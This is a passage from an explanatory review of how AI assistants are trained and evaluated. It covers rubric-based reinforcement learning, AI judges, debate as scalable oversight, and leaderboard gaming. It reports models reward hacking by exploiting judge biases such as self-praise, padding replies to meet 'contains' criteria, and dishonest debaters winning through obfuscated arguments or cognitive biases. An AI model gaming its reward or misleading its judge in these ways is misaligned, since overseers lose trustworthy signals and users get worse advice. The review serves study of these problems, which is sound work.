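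| Domain | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel considered about two thirds of the model's new credits wrong. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend, but it never came close to zero. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as wrong only if the panel was unanimous. The weak judge produced the same pattern in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

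The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge gave credit for a reply that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, the assistant might earn credit for "names a benefit the daughter could claim and explains how to apply" just by naming the benefit. In the second, a judge credited claims that the reply only implied. In the third, a judge accepted a passage that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in checking rubrics rather than in one model's weaknesses.

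It is hard to prove from such runs that a judge's bias caused the damage, because real judges have many biases and nobody knows the true quality of the replies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. They gave a bonus on top of an AI judge's score whenever a reply had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, and its total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the medical runs, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

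The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies. This is a problem for developers because the biases a model exploits first are also the ones that look most like quality at the start of training.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared replies from the medical model trained with the strong judge with replies from the same model before training. The panel's members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

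On seven-point scales, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Still, in a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

The second row of the daughter's example shows the likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a reply for *containing* something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that depend on the reply being correct or leaving something out. The formula allows separate weights for errors, but no rubric in their training data used them. This is understandable, since it is much easier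 to list the facts a reply should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not run the obvious test, which would be to retrain the model on rubrics that give more weight to errors. Their computing budget also allowed only one run per configuration.

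A more basic objection is that the reference panel consists of AI judges, and no person compared the two sets of replies. On single criteria, the panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with one another. That is weak evidence of how reliable their overall preferences are, and the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it was checking. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI judges favoured longer replies, but that bias can't explain this result, because the panel preferred the untrained model's shorter replies.

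The comparison also creates a problem for proponents of rubrics. A verdict given without a rubric is an overall preference, the kind of judgement that rubrics were supposed to improve on. If such a verdict can show that a rubric is bad, developers still rely on a standard that nobody has written down. Sparrow's developers accepted something similar when they kept a catch-all rule to find harms that their specific rules had missed. Proponents can accept this reliance too, as long as they treat the overall verdict as a reason to revise the rubric and don't train on it.

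### Making the judge harder to fool

Some remedies keep the rubric unchanged but change how training uses the judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues first showed how much the choice of judge matters by training one small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

Simply averaging two judges did not help. A pair that scored 0.296 and 0.338 individually scored 0.307 together. Ignoring the roughly 5% of replies on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best version used a different pair, gave more weight to the more certain judge, and again ignored disputed replies. It scored 0.364. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant.

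The method is sensitive to the cutoff for what counts as disputed. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, a slightly more permissive cutoff lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, which is worse than the score with nothing ignored. The researchers also chose the medical cutoff on a sample of the same benchmark. They acknowledge a safety problem as well, which is that the method discards a warning if only one of the two judges flags a reply as dangerous.

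In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method. They removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the model could not rely on the same trick to score well every time. They scored all replies to a prompt against the same reduced rubric to keep the comparison fair. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and checked progress with a stronger model that cost 20 times as much.

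Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. Dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the run where dropout helped most, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

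The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done nearly as well without dropout. The training judge's score does not show when that moment comes, but Mahmoud and colleagues offer one way to find it without a second judge. They had the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those replies fell when the rubric was removed. In all four runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

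Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "uses clear language" and "is easy to follow", which make dropout less effective. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's score.

None of this helps with an error the rubric doesn't cover. Removing criteria at random can't add the missing warning about the tablets, and two judges using the same incomplete rubric will both reward the long reply.

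### Repairing the rubric

Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest fix, a length penalty. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it cut the average reply from 3,869 to 1,815 characters. The HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, so the extra length had not been helping even by the rubric's own measure. A length penalty addresses only one kind of failure, though, and other teams have looked for ways to find the gaps in a rubric before training starts.

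Rubrics that a language model writes without help can be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two replies on a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics written from the prompt alone. They then refined the rubrics using eight sample replies. If more than two of the eight met a criterion, they split it into finer ones. For example, "discusses the mother's safety" might become "recommends a medical assessment after two falls". They also removed duplicates, gave overlapping criteria less weight, and dropped any criterion that favoured a weaker model's replies over a stronger model's. With the refined rubrics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%.

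That last filter assumes that the stronger model writes the better reply. This assumption is usually safe in mathematics but less safe in the daughter's case, since a more capable model may also be better at telling her what she wants to hear.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric by trying to exploit it. One language model writes a bad reply that earns full marks. If a second model confirms that the reply is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In their simplest example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, 3.12 percentage points more than the best competing method. The average rubric hardly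 grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

In training, these rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases across three models and five measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad reply. The researchers acknowledge that if the model that confirms the flaws makes a mistake, the mistake ends up in the revised rubric. There is little risk of that in the Paris example, but in the daughter's case the same model might classify a reply as seriously flawed because it doesn't urge her to move in. The repaired rubric would then penalise every reply that leaves the choice to her.

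Jia and colleagues at Alibaba go furthest and drop fixed rubrics. Their judge compares two replies and writes criteria for that pair based on how they differ. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2 depending on which reply does better, and a program computes the weighted average. If only one reply to the daughter mentions the tablets, the judge can add a criterion about them that nobody had planned. A general document sets out how to write the criteria and which failures are never acceptable, and developers can edit it without retraining the judge. Jia and colleagues report better results than earlier reward models on four benchmarks, and consistent gains when they trained an assistant this way.

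They improved the general document by trying changes and keeping those that best predicted human preferences on about 2,000 labelled pairs. One of Shen and colleagues' two benchmarks also consists of human preferences, collected as votes on Chatbot Arena. Preference feedback is therefore still used to judge whether a rubric is good. If the people who labelled the pairs slightly preferred flattery, a principle that favours flattery would pass. But a person reading the document can see that principle and remove it, which is an advantage over a reward model. Jia and colleagues allow for this in specialised fields, where experts examine the judge's errors and rewrite the principles by hand.

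### Ambiguity and conflict in published specifications

A rubric's authors can repair it only if they know what they want from the reply. Constitutions and model specifications are supposed to define this, but their principles can be vague or conflicting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that such principles leave a great deal of discretion to raters and training algorithms.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how often this happens. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, without caveats. The assistant can't fully do as the user asks and also protect the business from a bad decision. Twelve models from Anthropic,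 OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. On over 70,000 of them, the models' replies differed substantially in which value they favoured.

The researchers then gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it. They were most interested in requests on which all five failed, because if five very different replies all break the rules, perhaps no reply could have followed them. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests where the models behaved most alike and on 9.7% of those where they differed most. The researchers read through examples and found principles that directly contradicted each other.

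These rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because the requests were designed to cause conflict. Replies that the judges considered ambiguous also counted as failures, and the five models, all from one company, may share a fault. But the researchers found contradictions by reading the text itself, and those don't depend on the exact rate.

They also found the opposite problem, where the models took completely different approaches to some requests and all of them passed. In these cases the specification rules out bad replies but doesn't help choose between a mediocre one and a good one, a gap Sparrow's rules also left.

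Any two of the three judges gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42, close to that of Sparrow's preference raters, though the tasks and measures are too different for a strict comparison. The detailed public specification had clearly not made the judging easy, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principle.

Zhang and colleagues consider such disagreements useful because each one points to a passage that needs a clearer definition or another example. This is the best argument for written standards. The developer can look up and rewrite a rule that two judges disagree about, but learns nothing from two raters' disagreement about a reply except that they disagree.

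Better wording will settle judges' disagreements about what a principle means, but not their disagreements about values. Even a rule that leaves the decision to the family will strike some people as wrong. The two social workers would still disagree, but both could read the rule and ask the developer to change it.

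## The case for giving human judges help from AI

Someone still has to apply a clear rule to a particular reply, and even the people who wrote the rule can misapply it. A user trying to trick Sparrow asked it for help finding a boyfriend who was "kind and caring, like you". Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love, and that the user was looking for a man while it was "clearly not a male".

Glaese and colleagues print an edited version of their Slack discussion of this reply. One of them objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was female. Another answered that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and called the reply pretty good. The first agreed. A third then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male" instead of saying it had no gender, and asked whether this was because chatbots like Siri tend to be female. Sparrow had no need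 to bring up gender, and the person who made the first correction had missed that.

A single rating would have recorded a broken rule, a good reply or a flawed one, depending on which researcher gave it and when, even though these researchers knew the rules well. An ordinary rater sees the reply briefly and alone, as did the people misled by Wen and colleagues' models, and has nobody to point out what they overlooked. Glaese and colleagues hypothesize that subtle cases can't be judged correctly without this kind of back-and-forth, but one hand-picked exchange can't show how common such cases are.

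Proponents of assisted judgement conclude that developers should improve the conditions in which people judge before giving up on human judgement. Groups of researchers can't discuss every reply, so these proponents want AI models to supply the evidence, corrections and counter-arguments instead.

### From a citation to a debate

The simplest help is a citation, like the web excerpt of up to 500 characters that raters saw next to Sparrow's replies. A rater can use it to check that a carer's allowance exists, but not to check a claim that depends on several sources together, because Sparrow could use only one excerpt at a time. An excerpt can also mislead out of context, and then the rater needs someone to point that out.

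A model can help a rater by writing a critique that points out flaws in a reply. The rater can then check one suspicious sentence instead of searching the whole reply for mistakes. Early evidence was mixed. According to Glaese and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. In the same year, Parrish and colleagues found that showing people explanations for answers did not improve their accuracy.

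A critique can be wrong too, so the next step is to let the first model respond. In the debate method that Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend different answers to the same question. They take turns making arguments and rebutting each other's, and then a person decides which model won. If developers train on these verdicts, each model learns to win debates, and the hope is that the best way to win is to defend the right answer.

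Irving has since changed one part of the design. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he says that the judge must be able to speak during the debate, to ask questions or say what they think so far. Otherwise an honest debater may not find out until the end that the judge misunderstood an early point. A dishonest debater can also use what the judge says to learn what they are likely to fall for. Irving accepts this risk because he wouldn't trust a method that was safe only if the models knew little about the person judging them.

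He also explains that a debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones until it reaches facts that the judge can check. Few useful facts are known to everybody, but citations let the judge check many more.

### Why the truth might win

Debate depends on the claim that a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while an honest opponent has to find only one place where it fails.

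Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge working alone might have to check them all. An honest opponent who knows where the error is can say which half contains it, then which quarter, and after ten rounds the judge has one step left to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that people could oversee even complex tasks with very few judgements. Earlier theory had shown that debaters with unlimited computing power could help a judge with limited computing power decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

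Irving gives a political example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, drafted state bills with obscure clauses that gave him power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out before the vote, and the trick would have failed, because the legislators didn't need Moses's skill to understand a clause once someone showed it to them.

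The opponent does have to find the mistake, though. Beth Barnes, a colleague of Irving's at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems, before judges who had not seen the problems. She found and fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, but then found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there must be one somewhere, and the dishonest debater would answer that a real mistake would be easy to name. In the example above, an opponent who had to guess which half was faulty in every round would find the faulty step once in 1,024 debates.

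Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Theorists proposed a protocol in 2025 to reduce the problem, but Irving said in 2026 that there is still no good solution. He thinks any method in which models help people supervise models may have this problem, including the AI-written judgements behind constitutional AI.

The judge must also be able to follow the decisive point, and must not make mistakes that consistently favour one side. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a cognitive bias, and 121 of 196 judges (62%) sided with that debater. Recognising the trick didn't seem to help, since 8 of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to a bias still chose the debater who exploited it. Judges who decided based on inconsistencies in the arguments chose that debater in only 2 of 8 cases. These samples are very small,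 but developers may do better to teach judges to look for contradictions than to warn them about biases.

### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Kenton and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text the same year, and it no longer consistently beat asking the judge directly.

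Hiding the text from the judge guarantees that the debaters know something the judge doesn't. This is realistic when a model has read thousands of documents, but less so when both sides know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debate condition, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

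Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. Sceptics improved under both methods, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

The single-adviser method matters because it resembles ordinary preference training, in which one model learns to win one person's approval. Rahman and colleagues break down their results in enough detail to calculate how often each method would have rewarded a wrong position.

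| | Judge sided with an AI defending the correct position | Judge sided with an AI defending the wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 84% | 63% |
| Debate | 70% | 30% |

A developer who trained on the advisers' success would reward wrong positions 63% of the time, compared with 30% with debate. That drop is a large improvement for a safety signal, even though overall accuracy rose by only about seven points.

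By the same figures, however, people who just want to know whether a claim is true would be better informed by an adviser than by a debate, if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time and they trusted it as much as people did here. A daughter asking about a benefit would probably do better with a good assistant's plain answer. Debate is more useful to a developer who doesn't yet know whether the assistant is good.

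Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with 507 people across five experiments. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued in three turns of at most 100 words, and each person judged only one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance.

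The gain of 16 points is less impressive than it looks, because a group that starts at 41% due to many members' false beliefs would reach 50% if everyone gave up those beliefs and guessed. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but by their own statistical test this could also be chance.

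Several judges did better than one. With weighted voting, groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Letting judges talk to each other was riskier. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels. Discussion helped Sparrow's developers correct a mistake, but group members who share a misconception can also persuade their best member to accept it.

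### When an AI model is the judge

People are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheap model to judge debates between stronger ones, but this has worked less well than using people. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

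These judges were right about 85% of the time before they read anything, so the debaters had less to teach them than to teach people. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 result consistent with this, in which debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 combinations of task, models and format, at least 70% of the judge's remaining errors came from accepting a wrong answer. The critics also made up objections, at rates of 0.8 to 1.7% on one benchmark and 3.0 to 10.7% on programming problems. Made-up objections do damage even when they fail to convince the judge, because a judge who learns to distrust every objection will miss the real ones.

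Researchers have also begun to train models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first responds, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. They also cite an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which training with a weaker AI judge made answers more accurate, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

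### Whether the better persuader wins

Sceptics object that a debate rewards the side that persuades the judge, which may not be the side that is right. This worry has grown as models have become more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. In their first three experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes discussing it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters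 did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and an AI model raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage probably came from the number of claims it made, which is a problem for debate. A typical AI message had 294 words, against 54 for an elite debater, and the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could barely tell when claims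 were false, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a debate could become a contest to make more claims. But each participant heard only one side, as a rater does in ordinary preference training. Irving argued in 2024 on Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* that human feedback already rewards manipulation, and debate at least adds another model that can point it out. In his early work on RLHF at OpenAI, the model's replies had a word limit, so it learned to use longer words, which raters mistook for intelligence. An opponent could have pointed out that the long words added nothing.

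So perhaps opposed persuaders cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, but a simple model, similar to the one behind reward models, shows what it would require:

P(true side wins) = sigmoid(t + s_true − s_false)

Here t is the advantage a position gets from being true, including what the judge already knows, and s_true and s_false are the two sides' persuasive skills. If the skills are equal, the result depends only on t. The 70.1% accuracy that Rahman and colleagues found after debate then corresponds to a t of about 0.85. The false side would win most debates only if its skill exceeded the true side's by more than 0.85. A debater with that much more skill would win at least 70% of debates on questions where truth helped neither side.

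Cancelling out is therefore not enough, because the judge does no better than chance when t is zero. The experiments with people suggest that t is positive but modest, and that much of it was there before the debate started. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill did more for the side with the evidence, although their debaters had a text to draw on.

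Having two copies of one model debate each other equalises their general skill, but not how well they can defend their assigned answers. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. This gives the correct answer an advantage when the model believes it, but a disadvantage when the model shares a common misconception. Developers can also accidentally create an imbalance by training a model to refuse to argue for certain positions.

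Limiting the length of arguments is an easy precaution that stops either side from overwhelming the judge with claims. Carro and colleagues set a limit, though they did so to keep the judges' attention. A limit wouldn't make judges any better at recognising a false claim, and the length-limited model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment was still about as persuasive as the average coached debater.

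Overall, the evidence favours debate over a single persuasive AI, but it does not show that the truth reliably wins. Irving now holds a similar view. He left DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, then co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that today's models can sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy falls, whereas people can debate for hours, so current experiments are weak evidence about much stronger systems. His best guess about what will work still includes such methods, but only together with research on how models learn and how they acquire stable personalities. He said that none of the methods now in use definitely works at scale.

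### Debating what to value

A debate about whether the daughter should give up her job would be partly about facts. If one model argued that she could live on the carer's allowance, the other could cite the actual amount. If one said that a care home was the only safe option, the other could describe alarms and home visits. False claims are easier to expose than to defend in such exchanges, and the judge comes to understand each option better. The first objection to Sparrow's reply was also about a fact, and rereading the conversation settled it.

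Once the facts are clear, the models may still disagree about how much her independence should count against her mother's. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used subjective questions like this, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer, so nobody can calculate the judge's accuracy. In the formula above, t is zero and the more persuasive side wins. The policy proposals in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were largely of this type, and the AI models easily changed people's minds about them. Much of that change was temporary, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. A developer who recorded the judge's verdict straight after a debate would be training partly on an opinion the judge no longer held by the following year.

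Rewarding the model that wins a debate about values would therefore be a mistake. The developer could instead reward each model for accurate statements and for objections the other model had to concede, and leave the final choice to the user. Some of the help would have to be cooperative. Glaese and colleagues expect that models and people will also need to work out together what a question means, and two opponents trying to win have little reason to do that.

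People can supply part of this help. Irving suggested on Clearer Thinking that someone from a culture could write a short note about what is acceptable there, and raters would see the note whenever it was relevant. His example was a note that people in some culture eat dogs. A rater who finds this repellent can still judge whether a reply respects the custom. For the daughter's question, a former carer could write that many people in the daughter's position regret leaving work without a date for going back. Raters would still disagree about what she should do, but they could agree that a reply that doesn't mention this risk leaves out something she needs to know.

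## Whether assistants can be evaluated without an agreed definition of success

A developer who gives raters such notes will want to know whether the notes improve the assistant's advice. The same question arises with narrower questions, rubrics and debates, because a developer cannot improve a training method without recognising an improvement. For open-ended questions, the available measures are people's votes, AI judges, rubrics and safety tests. These mostly repeat the training signal, so they share its flaws. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, measured whether users liked the replies, as did the clicks used in training.

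CASP avoids the problem because the laboratory that measures a protein's shape has no part in predicting it. Nobody can independently measure whether advice to the daughter is good, so the dispute is over whether combining several unreliable measures can replace a reliable one.

### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if it would give the same result with other raters or on another day. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Developers can estimate reliability by repeating the measurement, but they need independent evidence about what is being measured to establish validity.

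In classical test theory, a score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ratings of medical replies had a reliability of 0.43, which caps that correlation at about 0.66. A jury of AI judges had a reliability of 0.47, but Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury was probably more consistent with itself, not better at judging.

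High reliability does not guarantee that the ratings measure safety, however. All hundred raters could prefer a warm reply telling the daughter to stop her mother's tablets over a curt one that sends her to the doctor, and they would all have chosen the less safe reply.

In July 2026, Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena, began publishing provisional scores based on votes from a reward model instead of people. Arena reports that the resulting ranking of new models correlates at over 0.98 with the ranking from real votes. Two weeks earlier, it had started checking the facts in models' replies and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. The popularity ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models' claims are true, even though software can reproduce it almost exactly.

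### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes, with one rating for each model instead of one reward for each reply. *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models the same way, explains that a gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. For other gaps:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes. Because small leads can easily be due to chance, Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in all the ratings.

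Voters tend to like long, heavily formatted replies. In 2024, LMSYS, the group then behind the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds the length of the replies and their numbers of headings, list items and bold passages to the formula. The fit then estimates how much each of these features affects the votes, and the model's score excludes those effects. Suppose a model beats a rival 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in the formula's units, and its longer replies account for 0.25 of that. The corrected gap is 0.16, or a win rate of 54%. Style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

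*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons of 116 models from a French site of the same kind and found that bold type had the strongest association with votes of any formatting feature. Correcting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 models, but the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985. Formatting therefore affects individual models' ratings but does not explain much of the overall ranking.

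The correction can remove too much or too little. If better models also organise their replies better, it removes some real quality. It also adjusts only for features someone has thought to count, and praise for the user isn't one of them. Arena acknowledges that good formatting helps people, and that the deeper worry is a polished reply that hides its errors.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and the reply to it

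Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited about two million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it launched Llama 4. Some of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Picking the highest of several uncertain scores gives an inflated result. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models scoring between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The team also simulated the advantage of picking the highest score, but the paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

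LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated figures depend on the researchers' arbitrary choice of spread between variants. It points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also denies favouring large companies and says its testing policy had been public since March 2024.

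A rough calculation supports the company's claim about the size of the effect. The margins of error for the two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores lies about two standard errors above the average, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it could still move a model above several rivals on a leaderboard where scores are close.

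But voters' tastes are a bigger problem than chance. LMArena argues that any larger boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", which is true only if votes measure quality. When 27 variants really differ, picking the one with the most votes rewards whatever voters like, including any flattery. Llama 4 illustrates this risk. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

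Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data from the site. As the share of this data increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. This fairly limits the claim, but a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere is what one would expect if the model had learned the test.

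Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets every company test several variants before release. It marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with the inflation from chance. Companies still privately receive the scores of their unreleased variants, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. Willison complained in 2025 that this kind of selective publication gives companies a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the new policy leaves that incentive in place.

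Chandna and colleagues' replication showed that the votes behind such leaderboards contain some information about quality, so *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. But the votes don't contain enough information to certify a model as accurate, let alone safe.

### AI judges and their own answers

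Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2023 finding that AI judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Arena reports that judges such as GPT-5 do less well on harder comparisons, where both replies are strong, and that its own reward model predicts votes 8 to 10% more accurately than they do.

The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges mark reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, for an agreement score of 0.53 after correcting for chance. Both ranked the tools in the same order, but the top tool's lead over the second was statistically significant in only one judge's marks.

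Some biases of AI judges are easier to remove than others. Many judges favour an option because of where it appears in the list, and developers can cancel this by shuffling the order. People can have the same bias. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) described a correction for voters who favoured the reply on the left in a new type of comparison. Problems with length are harder to correct, since a judge that doesn't detect padding won't penalise it. In a test with 100 synthetic conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge identified 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

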